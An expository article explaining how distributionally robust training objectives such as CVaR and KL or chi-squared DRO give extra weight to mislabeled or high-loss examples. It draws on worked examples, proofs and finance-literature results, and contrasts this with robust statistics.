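# Over-pessimism and outlier sensitivity of worst-case training objectives

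## What do worst-case training objectives ask for, and what counts as an outlier?

Supervised machine learning fits a model to labeled examples, such as photographs paired with the name of the object in each. A loss function gives each prediction a number, which is higher the worse the prediction matches the label. Most training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average loss. A smaller family of methods minimises the loss in the worst case that an imagined adversary can produce, so that the model still performs well when conditions change after training. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace one branch of this family to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to buy when the buyer knows only the mean and variance of demand.

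In worst-case training, an adversary gives more weight to examples with high losses. Mislabeled examples tend to have high losses, so the model can end up training on errors.

### From the average to the worst case

Write $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ for the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$ with label $y$. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimises the average over the $n$ training examples:

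$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

A classifier can have high average accuracy and still fail on a rare class. ISIC2019, a collection of skin images that Li and Wang (2026) used in *Beyond Small-Loss*, holds 25,331 pictures in eight diagnostic categories. Of these, 12,875 show ordinary moles and 239 show dermatofibromas, a kind of benign nodule. A classifier that got every dermatofibroma wrong would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) cites half a dozen earlier works in which models trained to minimize average loss did poorly on minority subpopulations.

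Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average over the training data with the expected loss under the least favourable distribution $Q$ in a set $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

The ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ usually contains every distribution within some distance $\rho$ of the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which puts weight $1/n$ on each training example. At $\rho = 0$ the set contains only $\hat P_n$, so DRO reduces to ERM. As $\rho$ grows, the set includes distributions that differ more from the training data, and DRO minimizes the worst expected loss over all of them.

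A model trained to guard against implausible distributions may become worse, or less confident, on the ones that matter. This is over-pessimism, and outliers are one cause of it, but it can also occur when the data are perfectly clean. For example, early DRO used ambiguity sets that fixed only a few moments, such as the mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share the same moments, so such sets always include some implausible ones.

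### Adversaries that reweight and adversaries that move

How one measures distance decides what the adversary can do. With an f-divergence, the adversary can only change how much each training example counts. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is $D_f(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(dQ/dP)]$, and it is infinite if $Q$ puts any weight where $P$ has none. On a training set this means choosing non-negative weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that sum to one, within the budget

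$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(n w_i) \le \rho.$$

Taking $f(t) = t\log t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and $f(t) = \tfrac12 (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. An adversary can drop half of the examples and double the weight of the rest if the limit on the divergence is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for KL, or $0.5$ for chi-squared.

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) uses a blunter rule. No example may receive more than $1/\alpha$ times its original weight, for some fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The adversary then does best by putting the maximum on the highest losses, so the objective equals the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) gives it in an equivalent form that is easier to optimise:

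$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell(\theta; x, y)-\eta)_+\big]\right\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ sets negative values to zero and the best $\eta$ is the threshold above which a fraction $\alpha$ of the losses lie.

CVaR is attractive because it protects minority groups that nobody has identified. If every group of interest makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, no group's average loss can exceed $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$, because no set of that size can do worse than the worst $\alpha$ of all examples. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) prove this bound in *DORO* and show that chi-squared DRO with budget $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)^2$ gives a looser one. CVaR needs no group labels, only a guess at the size of the smallest group. For the dermatofibromas, that guess would be about 0.9 percent, and the objective would be the average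 loss over roughly the 239 images with the highest loss, whether or not they show dermatofibromas.

Wasserstein DRO lets the adversary alter the examples themselves. Think of $P$ as a pile of sand and of $Q$ as the shape one wants to give it. If moving a unit of sand from $z$ to $z'$ costs $c(z,z')$, the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to do the whole job:

$$W_c(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,[c(z,z')],$$

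where $\pi$ ranges over joint distributions with marginals $P$ and $Q$, that is, over transport plans. Many formulations make it infinitely expensive to change a label, so the adversary moves only inputs. The budget limits the average distance, which leaves the adversary free to push a few examples a long way and leave the others where they are.

Adversarial training takes away that freedom by giving each example its own fixed budget $r$:

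$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le r} \; \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is a perturbation of the input, and the label $y_i$ stays the same. The method defends against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model err. For images, $r$ often limits the change in each pixel to a few brightness levels. A person wouldn't notice so small a change, but it may completely change an ordinarily trained classifier's answer.

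### Shift after training, corruption before it

All of the objectives above treat the training data as a sound starting point and the future as the threat. Real training sets have their own defects. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, set out the whole sequence of events as a chain:

$$P \xrightarrow{\text{contamination}} P_{\text{train}} \xrightarrow{\text{sampling}} \hat P_n \xrightarrow{\text{shift}} P_{\text{test}}.$$

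$P$ is the clean distribution we want to learn. The training set is a finite sample from $P_{\text{train}}$, a corrupted version of $P$. The model is then evaluated on $P_{\text{test}}$, which may also differ from $P$.

The standard description of the corruption comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1964 modelled contaminated data as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{train}} = (1-\epsilon)\,P + \epsilon\, P_{\text{outlier}}.$$

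In Huber's model, a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data, called the contamination level, comes from an arbitrary distribution $P_{\text{outlier}}$, and the rest comes from $P$. An outlier here is a training example that does not come from $P$, such as a picture of a dog in a collection of handwritten digits, or a typical picture with the wrong label. If annotators mislabel a random fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples, the result fits Huber's model exactly, with $P_{\text{outlier}}$ consisting of ordinary inputs with wrong labels.

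In practice, label noise seldom affects all classes equally, and Huber's mixture then describes it less well. Suppose melanomas make up 5 percent of a skin collection and annotators record 40 percent of them as moles. Only 2 percent of all labels are wrong. But Huber's mixture keeps the same fraction, $1-\epsilon$, of every part of the clean data before adding bad data. Only 60 percent of the melanomas are still labeled correctly, so the equation holds only for $\epsilon$ of at least 0.4. The strong contamination model, which Li and colleagues adopt, handles such cases better because it lets an adversary inspect the clean sample and replace any fraction $\epsilon$ of it. In this example, $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the fraction of labels that are wrong.

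Contamination and shift call for opposite responses, and Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, explain this by the order of moves. In DRO the statistician commits to a model first and the adversary picks the test distribution afterwards, so caution makes sense and the problem is a minimum over a maximum. In robust statistics, the field that deals with contaminated data, the adversary has already moved. The sample still contains information about the clean distribution, and the statistician can try to undo the damage by looking for a plausible clean distribution $Q$ that the model fits well:

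$$\min_\theta \; \min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta;x,y)],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of candidate corrections to the observed data. In its simplest form this means leaving out the examples with the highest losses, which are the ones CVaR keeps. Li and colleagues accordingly describe CVaR-based DRO as the opposite of robust estimation from contaminated data.

The two aims can conflict badly. Suppose that 5 percent of the training examples are outliers and that all of them have higher losses than any clean example. Under ERM they make up 5 percent of the examples that count toward the objective. Under CVaR they make up half with $\alpha = 0.1$ and all of them with $\alpha = 0.05$. In the skin collection, where protecting the dermatofibromas means training on the 0.9 percent of examples with the highest losses, an error rate of 1 percent would produce enough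 wrong labels to fill the whole objective. (Li and Wang cite figures showing that dermatology annotators disagree in 10 to 40 percent of cases, though disagreement is not the same as error.) Outliers can distort ERM too, since a single extreme value can shift an average by any amount. The conflict is also this severe only if the outliers have the highest losses, and other kinds of example have high losses too.

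### Four reasons for a high loss

*Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (Mindermann, Brauner et al., 2022), which looked for the most useful examples to train on, found several reasons why a model might do badly on an example. The label may be wrong, the input may be so ambiguous that no single label is right, the example may be correctly labelled but rare, or the model may not have learned it yet, as is true of nearly all examples at the start of training.

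Mislabeled examples are hard to distinguish from ambiguous ones, even in principle. If each input $x$ has exactly one true label $f(x)$, an example is mislabeled when its recorded label differs from $f(x)$. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) notes that this definition falls short when an input can belong to several classes, each with some probability. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gives examples of such inputs: a shape that could be a potato, a badly drawn 5, and a man whose exact age nobody could tell from the picture. An algorithm had flagged all of these as probable label errors, but human reviewers found no error. Even when all five reviewers agreed on a correction, the new label was sometimes wrong.

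Whether rare examples deserve attention depends on the goal. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, separate atypical examples, which lie in the thin tail of the clean distribution, from out-of-distribution examples, which lie outside it. Out-of-distribution examples are candidates for removal, but atypical ones are valid, and one may even want to collect more of them. Mindermann and colleagues, who wanted a low average test loss, use "outliers" for inputs with unusual features and consider them less worth learning. Someone using DRO to protect a minority may be using it because of those same examples.

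The loss does not distinguish between these cases. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded label. Any example whose label gets a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, whether it is a mole mislabeled as a melanoma, a lesion on which experts would disagree, a dermatofibroma, or an ordinary mole in the first epoch (the first pass through the data). Better training does not completely remove this overlap in losses. If an input belongs to one class with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.4, a perfect model still has a loss of 0.92 whenever the less likely label occurs.

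Li and Wang measured how far the losses of clean and mislabeled examples overlap on ISIC2019. They corrupted the labels themselves so that they knew which were wrong, then trained a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model that they left unchanged. The two loss distributions shared between 53 and 61 percent of their area. With 40 percent of labels flipped uniformly at random, the 39 percent of examples with the lowest losses were 95 percent clean, compared with 60 percent for a random selection. When they instead changed labels to similar-looking diagnoses, a low-loss selection of about the same size was 82 percent clean, and one of about 60 percent of the data was only 68 percent clean. The loss is therefore informative about random errors, but much less so about the plausible mistakes that people make. Li and Wang's conclusion that selecting examples by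 loss "fundamentally fails" in this setting is stronger than these numbers support. The overlap also depends on the set-up, and they cite typical figures of 20 to 30 percent for methods that also adjust part of the pretrained model.

Telling the kinds apart takes more information. Mindermann and colleagues compare an example's current loss with its loss under a second model, trained on separate data. If the second model does well on the example, the example is learnable but the first model hasn't learned it yet. If the second model also does badly, the example may be mislabeled, ambiguous or rare, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between these. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, separate mislabeled examples from rare ones by tracking what a model forgets. They trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs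 in ten classes, with 10 percent of the labels flipped at random, and then continued training it on the other half. During the initial training, the network learned many mislabeled examples at the same time as correct ones. Once it moved to the new data, it forgot the mislabeled ones quickly, whereas in related tests it forgot rare examples slowly. The time of forgetting identified mislabeled examples with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Measures taken during the initial training scored between 0.58 and 0.90.

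More recently, *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) reported that predictions for mislabeled images mostly disagree with the given label throughout training, while predictions for hard but correctly labeled images alternate between agreeing and disagreeing with it. All of these signals need a second model, a second round of training or a record of the whole run, whereas the adversary in a reweighting objective uses only the current losses.

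## Why does reweighting towards the worst case favour noisy examples?

At any point in training, each of the $n$ training examples has a loss $\ell_i$ under the current model. The adversary in f-divergence DRO chooses the weights $w_i$ that make $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$ as large as its budget $\rho$ allows. This multiplies each example's ordinary weight of $1/n$ by $n w_i$, a factor that depends on the example only through its loss $\ell_i$.

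### From losses to weights

Under the worst-case weighting, an example with a higher loss never gets a lower weight than one with a lower loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove this by contradiction in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* Suppose one example had a lower loss than another but a higher weight. Swapping the two weights would raise the weighted loss without changing the divergence, so the original weights could not have been the worst case.

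The exact weights come from the usual method of Lagrange multipliers. With a multiplier $\gamma$ for the budget and $\eta$ for the condition that the weights sum to one, every example with positive weight satisfies

$$f'(n w_i) = \frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\gamma}.$$

For the KL divergence, $f(t)=t\log t$ and $f'(t)=\log t+1$, so the weights are exponential in the loss:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\gamma}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\gamma}}.$$

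Here $\gamma$ acts as a temperature, and lowering it concentrates more weight on the highest losses. One can set a limit on the divergence and search for the $\gamma$ that reaches it, or fix $\gamma$ directly, which penalises the adversary in proportion to the divergence but sets no limit on it.

For the chi-squared divergence, $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ and $f'(t)=t-1$, so the weights are linear in the loss. As long as no weight reaches zero,

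$$n w_i = 1+\sqrt{2\rho}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average loss and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the losses. Examples with above-average losses gain weight in proportion to the excess, and the others lose it.

For CVaR, $n w_i$ is simply $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples and zero on the rest.

For small budgets, all smooth divergences behave like chi-squared. Blanchet and colleagues review a theorem which shows that, for bounded losses,

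$$\text{worst-case loss} \approx \bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{f''(1)}}\;\sigma.$$

DRO with a small budget therefore amounts to ERM plus a penalty on the spread of the losses. A few very high losses can account for most of that spread.

CVaR gives the simplest formula for how much weight outliers can gain. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples are outliers and all of them fall among the worst fraction $\alpha$. Each has $1/\alpha$ times its ordinary weight, so together they hold a share $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the total weight, which reaches 1 when $\epsilon=\alpha$. If only a fraction $\kappa$ of the outliers have losses that high, the share is $\kappa\epsilon/\alpha$. This is still more than their share $\epsilon$ under ERM if $\kappa>\alpha$, meaning that an outlier is more likely than the average example to land in the tail.

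### A hundred training examples

A training set of 100 examples might contain three groups. The model fits 90 easy examples well, with a loss of 0.1 each. It fits 8 correctly labeled minority examples less well, with a loss of 1 each, and 2 mislabeled examples very poorly, with a loss of 5 each. If the loss is cross-entropy, the model gives the recorded labels probabilities of about 0.90, 0.37 and 0.007. The groups then have the following shares of the weight.

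| Objective | 90 easy | 8 minority | 2 mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.05$ | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.02$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Chi-squared, $\rho=0.25$ | 74.9% | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| KL, $\rho=0.25$ (temperature about 2.04) | 72.3% | 10.0% | 17.7% |
| KL, temperature 1 ($\rho$ about 2.2) | 23.8% | 5.2% | 71.0% |

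CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ works as its users hope here, because $\alpha$ happens to equal the combined size of the minority and the mislabeled examples. It selects exactly these two groups and multiplies the weight of both by ten, so the minority still outweighs the errors by four to one. Someone who knew that the minority made up 8 percent of the data and chose $\alpha=0.08$ would leave out two minority examples and give the errors a quarter of the weight. A smaller $\alpha$ leaves out more of the minority, and at $\alpha=0.02$ CVaR selects only the errors.

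The chi-squared row uses a budget of 0.25, or 0.5 in the convention of Hu and colleagues, who write $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ without the factor of one half. The average loss is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.72. The formula multiplies the weight of an easy example by 0.83, of a minority example by 1.72 and of a mislabeled one by 5.66. The minority examples gain weight, but their total weight is now barely more than that of the mislabeled examples. The two mislabeled examples account for 87 percent of the variance of the losses, so a penalty on variance mostly penalizes failing to fit them.

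KL is worse for the minority. At the same budget of 0.25, the mislabeled examples hold nearly twice the minority's share of the weight. At temperature 1 they hold 71 percent, and the minority has less than it had under ERM. Much of the difference between the two KL rows comes from the budget, which is almost nine times as large at temperature 1, but lowering the temperature has limited benefit for the minority in any case. As the temperature falls, an example's share grows only while its loss is above the reweighted average, which the mislabeled examples push up. Once that average passes the minority's loss of 1, at a temperature of about 2.1, the minority starts to lose weight. Its share never exceeds 10 percent, and below a temperature of about 1.26 it is less than the original 8 percent.

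Limiting the divergence also limits how much weight outliers can receive. Under chi-squared, a group that makes up a fraction $\epsilon$ of the data can hold at most $\epsilon+\sqrt{2\rho\,\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}$ of the weight, which is 11.9 percent for the two mislabeled examples. If their losses doubled to 10, their share would rise only from 11.3 to 11.7 percent, although the minority's share would fall from 13.7 to 10.6 percent. Fixing the KL temperature sets no such limit. At temperature 1, the same doubling would raise the mislabeled examples' share from 71 to 99.7 percent.

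These shares describe one moment in training, because the losses change after each update and the adversary chooses the weights again. A model flexible enough to memorise the two wrong labels will eventually do so, and their weight will then fall, but memorising them may change its predictions on similar inputs. A less flexible model can't fit them without fitting other examples less well, so their losses and weights stay high.

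### ERM with a steeper loss

Hu and colleagues describe the same effect without an adversary. They call one loss steeper than another if its slope equals the other's slope times a factor that grows with the loss. Formally, for a model with a single real-valued output $\hat y$, the loss $\ell_{\text{steep}}$ is steeper than $\ell$ if

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat y} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}$$

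for some function $h$ that is non-negative, non-decreasing and not constant.

Their theorem concerns stationary points, which are parameter values where the gradient of the objective is zero. If $\theta^*$ is a stationary point of f-divergence DRO with loss $\ell$, then it is also a stationary point of plain ERM with some steeper loss.

The proof is short. To differentiate the worst-case loss, one can hold the adversary's weights at their worst-case values and differentiate the weighted sum, a fact known as Danskin's theorem. At $\theta^*$ this gives

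$$\frac1n\sum_i (n w_i^*)\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \hat y}\,\nabla_\theta\,\hat y_i = 0.$$

By the swapping argument, the weights never decrease as the loss increases, and we can choose equal weights for equal losses. So there is a non-decreasing function $h$ with $n w_i^* = h(\ell_i)$ for every example. Replacing the weight with $h(\ell_i)$ turns the equation into the condition for a stationary point of ERM with the steeper loss.

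Two losses for binary classification illustrate why steepness matters for outliers. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the margin $m=y\hat y$ is negative when the prediction is wrong. The logistic loss is $\ell=\log(1+e^{-m})$ and the exponential loss is $e^{-m}$. The size of the slope measures how strongly an example influences the model's output during training. For the logistic loss it is $e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, which never exceeds 1 however wrong the prediction is. For the exponential loss it is $e^{-m}$, which has no upper limit. The exponential loss is therefore steeper by a factor of $1+e^{-m}$, which equals $e^{\ell}$.

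That ratio is also the KL adversary's weight at temperature 1, before normalisation. With a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of KL divergence, the worst case is $\gamma\log\big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\gamma}\big)$. For the logistic loss with $\gamma=1$, minimising this is the same as minimising the average exponential loss. AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers and gives more weight to the examples they get wrong, minimises that loss. Blanchet and colleagues list AdaBoost among the methods derivable from DRO.

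In the 100-example case, the total pull is even more concentrated on the mislabeled examples than the weights are. With logistic losses, and adding up the sizes of the slopes while ignoring their directions, the two mislabeled examples supply 13 percent of the total pull under ERM and 93 percent under KL at temperature 1. The minority's share falls from 32 to 4 percent.

The other adversaries also have steeper losses. For CVaR, the loss is $(\ell-\eta)_+/\alpha$, which is flat below the threshold $\eta$ and $1/\alpha$ times as steep as $\ell$ above it. In regression with squared error, an example's pull is normally proportional to its residual (the gap between prediction and target). Chi-squared weights make the pull grow with the cube of the residual when the residual is large.

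Even with this theorem, one usually can't write down the steeper loss in advance and run ERM in place of DRO, because the function $h$ depends on the data, the budget and $\theta^*$ itself. The two methods may also take different paths to $\theta^*$, or converge to different stationary points. The second problem doesn't arise if the loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters, because $\theta^*$ is then a global minimum of both objectives. The theorem also requires a single output, so it covers binary classification and ordinary regression but not a network with one output for each of ten classes. The weight formulas at the start don't have this restriction.

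Hu and colleagues conclude that in regression, the steeper loss may protect against distribution shift but also causes what they call extreme sensitivity to outliers. In classification, they think it does more harm than good, partly because of further theorems about the error rate.

### The opposite correction in robust statistics

Robust statistics makes the same loss flatter. Alongside his contamination model, Huber proposed replacing squared error with a function that is quadratic for residuals up to a threshold $k$ and linear beyond it. An observation's pull on the fit grows in proportion to its residual under squared error, but stops growing at $k$ under Huber's loss. In the terms of Hu and colleagues, Huber's loss is less steep than squared error, while DRO makes squared error steeper.

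Suppose 98 of the 100 thermometers in a building read 20 degrees and the other 2 read 70. The task is to summarise the readings with a single number that has low squared error. ERM gives the average, 21 degrees. CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ gives 30, because the two high readings receive a fifth of the weight. With $\alpha=0.04$ or less it gives 45, halfway between the two values. Huber's loss with a threshold of 5 gives 20.1, and the median is 20.

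The right answer depends on why two thermometers read 70. If they are broken, the correct answer is 20, and CVaR's 30 is an error introduced by the adversary. If they hang in a boiler room and the estimate will also be used there, 20 is off by 50 degrees and some caution is justified. We can't tell from the readings alone which case we are in. DRO gives the tail more weight to guard against later shift, while robust statistics gives it less weight to correct for earlier contamination.

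The contrast is clearest when both sides choose weights. Blanchet and colleagues describe a result by Jiang and Xie in which a statistician estimates a number $\theta$ from observations $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n$ and picks the weights that make the squared error as *small* as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\omega>0}\;\sum_i \omega_i(\theta-\xi_i)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \frac{1}{\omega_i}=n^2.$$

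The constraint stops the statistician from setting any weight to zero. For a given $\theta$, the best weights are inversely proportional to the distance $|\theta-\xi_i|$, so an observation ten times as far away gets a tenth of the weight. A chi-squared adversary would instead give the farther observation more weight. Substituting the best weights into the objective gives $\big(\frac1n\sum_i|\theta-\xi_i|\big)^2$, which the median minimises.

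The adversary and the statistician sometimes choose weights from the same set. Suppose no weight may exceed $1/((1-\epsilon)n)$. The adversary maximises the weighted loss, which gives CVaR with $\alpha=1-\epsilon$. The statistician minimises it, which drops the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses. In the 100-example case, dropping 2 percent would remove both errors, and dropping 10 percent would also remove the minority.

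Pessimistic objectives are also often easier to optimise than optimistic ones, regardless of which suits the data better. If the loss is convex in the parameters, so is the worst case over any set of weights, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. A minimum of convex functions usually isn't, and Blanchet and colleagues note that the optimistic problems of robust statistics are typically non-convex.

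### What the finance literature proved about CVaR

Banks use CVaR, which they usually call expected shortfall, to summarise how much a portfolio might lose. One of its attractions is that it is coherent, meaning that it satisfies four axioms. A portfolio that never does worse than another must not count as riskier. Adding cash must reduce the risk by the amount added. Doubling every position must double the risk. Combining two portfolios must not create more risk than the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity. An older measure, value-at-risk (VaR), is the threshold that losses exceed with probability $\alpha$, and it can violate subadditivity.

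Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, found a conflict between subadditivity and robustness. They studied risk measures that are weighted averages of the quantiles of the loss distribution, a family that includes VaR and CVaR. A measure in this family is coherent only if a worse quantile never gets a lower weight than a better one. They then applied Frank Hampel's standard test from robust statistics. An estimator passes if a small change in the data-generating distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates, however large the sample.

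Every coherent member of the family fails this test when computed directly from the observed losses, for every underlying distribution on which it is defined. For CVaR, suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the distribution is replaced with losses of size $1/\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the new distribution becomes almost indistinguishable from the old one by the distance that the test uses, but the new losses alone still contribute $\epsilon\cdot\frac1\epsilon\cdot\frac1\alpha=1/\alpha$ to the CVaR. VaR passes wherever the distribution has a unique quantile at that level, because it depends on how many losses lie beyond the threshold and not on how far beyond it they lie. An average of quantiles that leaves out the most extreme ones also passes, but it is not coherent.

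This result is narrower than the statement that coherent risk measures are not robust, because it covers only weighted averages of quantiles, and not all coherent measures take that form. It also allows any contamination that leaves the measure finite, and Cont and colleagues point out that even the sample mean fails so strict a test. Since ERM minimises a sample mean, ERM and CVaR both fail the test, so it can't explain why outliers should harm one more than the other.

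Their second result does separate the two. They calculated how fast each measure changes when a small amount of probability moves to a loss of size $z$. With $q$ for the threshold above which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses lie, the rate for CVaR is

$$S(z)=\frac{(z-q)_+}{\alpha}+q-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

Above the threshold, this grows without limit at slope $1/\alpha$, compared with a slope of 1 for the mean. In the 100-example case, raising the losses on both mislabeled examples from 5 to 6 raises the average loss by 0.02 and the CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$ by 0.2. Banks use much smaller values of $\alpha$. Cont and colleagues used 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio at Société Générale, with $\alpha=0.01$, and obtained a CVaR of \$9.3 million and a VaR of \$8.9 million. By their formula, adding a single loss of \$20 million raises the CVaR by about 12 percent.

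Both results concern the estimated risk of a given portfolio, whereas training corresponds to searching for the portfolio with the lowest estimated risk. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2009), in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization*, studied that search by simulation. They generated returns for five stock indices from known distributions, found the portfolio with the lowest CVaR in each simulated history, and then calculated its true CVaR. With 50 months of normally distributed returns, the true monthly CVaR of the chosen portfolios ranged from 4.65 to 7.23 percent across 50 simulations. The optimisation tended to pick portfolios whose risk the sample understated. In the market with the heaviest tail, the estimated CVaRs lay between about 11 and 50 percent, while the true ones lay between 27 and 106 percent.

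Every extreme return in the simulated histories came from the true distribution, not from corrupted data. The simulations therefore show the weakness of a tail average that rests on very few observations, since the worst 5 percent of 50 months is only two or three months. They don't show that CVaR is not robust to outliers, although people sometimes cite this work, or its journal version, *Conditional value‐at‐risk in portfolio optimization* (2011), as evidence of that. A model trained with CVaR on clean data has the same small-sample problem when $\alpha n$ is small.

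A fragile objective leads to a fragile solution in some problems but not others. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* reports that in many simple optimisation problems CVaR generally leads to robust solutions and VaR does not, which reverses the ranking that Cont and colleagues found for estimates. With squared error, the solution can be fragile. If the two faulty thermometers read 1,020 degrees instead of 70, the CVaR estimate with $\alpha=0.1$ rises from 30 to 220, while the average rises from 21 to 40.

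Classification with the logistic loss is less sensitive to noisy examples. However high a mislabeled example's loss, its pull on the model's output is at most $1/n$ under ERM and $1/(\alpha n)$ under CVaR. With $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR limit is ten times the ERM limit. Under KL with a fixed temperature, one example can take nearly all of the weight, so its pull can be up to $n$ times as large as under ERM.

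## Does this happen on real data, and is noise the only cause of over-pessimism?

The weight formulas show how much influence a mislabeled example can gain, but not whether real datasets contain enough such examples to do harm. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues studied this using COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida. The task is to predict who will be arrested again within two years.

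### Cleaning a dataset and spoiling it again

On the 5,049 training examples, CVaR and chi-squared DRO both did worse than ERM and were less stable during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues then removed 1,000 examples in five rounds, taking those with the highest losses each time. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both DRO methods performed well and were stable. When the researchers then flipped 20 percent of the remaining labels, the DRO methods became poor and unstable again, while ERM hardly changed.

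The label flipping is the best evidence here, because the flipped labels were known to be wrong and nothing else about the data had changed. It shows that wrong labels alone can make DRO fail at a noise level where ERM still works. But that level was high. With 20 percent of labels wrong, CVaR with any $\alpha$ up to 0.2 could in principle train only on mislabeled examples.

The removal is harder to interpret, because high losses don't always come from errors. COMPAS probably has many ambiguous examples. Two people of the same age with the same criminal history may differ in whether the police arrest them again, and then no model can fit both, although neither record is wrong. Removing the fifth of the data with the highest loss takes out many of these examples, and perhaps also members of the small groups that DRO is supposed to protect. DRO would become more stable whether or not the removed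 examples were errors. So the experiment shows that high-loss examples make DRO unstable on COMPAS, but not that those examples are errors. Someone would have to check the removed records against court files to find out.

### Unavoidable loss in correct data

DRO makes a poor choice in a small example from Agarwal and Zhang (2022), *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, even though the example contains no errors. The task is to predict an outcome with either 0.3 or 0.6, using squared error as the loss. The outcome may come from either of two distributions. Under the first, it is always 0.1. Under the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even 0.5, the best prediction if any number were allowed, would have an expected loss of 0.25.

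| Prediction | Loss if always 0.1 | Loss if 0 or 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

DRO chooses 0.6, which lowers the loss by 0.03 under the random distribution and raises it by 0.21 under the predictable one. Nearly all of the loss under the random distribution is unavoidable, but DRO's objective includes all of it, so that distribution determines the choice.

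Agarwal and Zhang propose minimising the worst regret instead, where regret is the loss minus the lowest loss that any available model achieves on the same distribution. That rule chooses 0.3. They also give a case where it does worse than DRO. One model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, another has losses of slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4, and a third has losses of 0 and 1. The worst regret is 0.5 for the first model and slightly more for the second, so the regret rule chooses the first. DRO chooses the second, which is almost as good on the first distribution and far better on the other.

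### When the worst case ranks classifiers as the average does

Classification has a further problem that doesn't depend on noise. People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one). Hu and colleagues prove that with this loss, ranking classifiers by their worst case over an f-divergence set gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error rates, except where the worst case has reached 100 percent.

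This happens because the loss takes only two values. The adversary moves as much weight as the budget allows from right predictions to wrong ones, and that amount depends only on the error rate $R$. For chi-squared DRO, the worst-case error rate is $R+\sqrt{2\rho\,R(1-R)}$, capped at 1, which is the same formula as the earlier limit on a group's weight. With $\rho=0.25$, an error rate of 10 percent becomes 31 percent and one of 20 percent becomes 48 percent. For CVaR, the worst-case error rate is $R/\alpha$, also capped at 1, so with $\alpha=0.1$ all classifiers with error rates of 10 percent or more tie at 100 percent.

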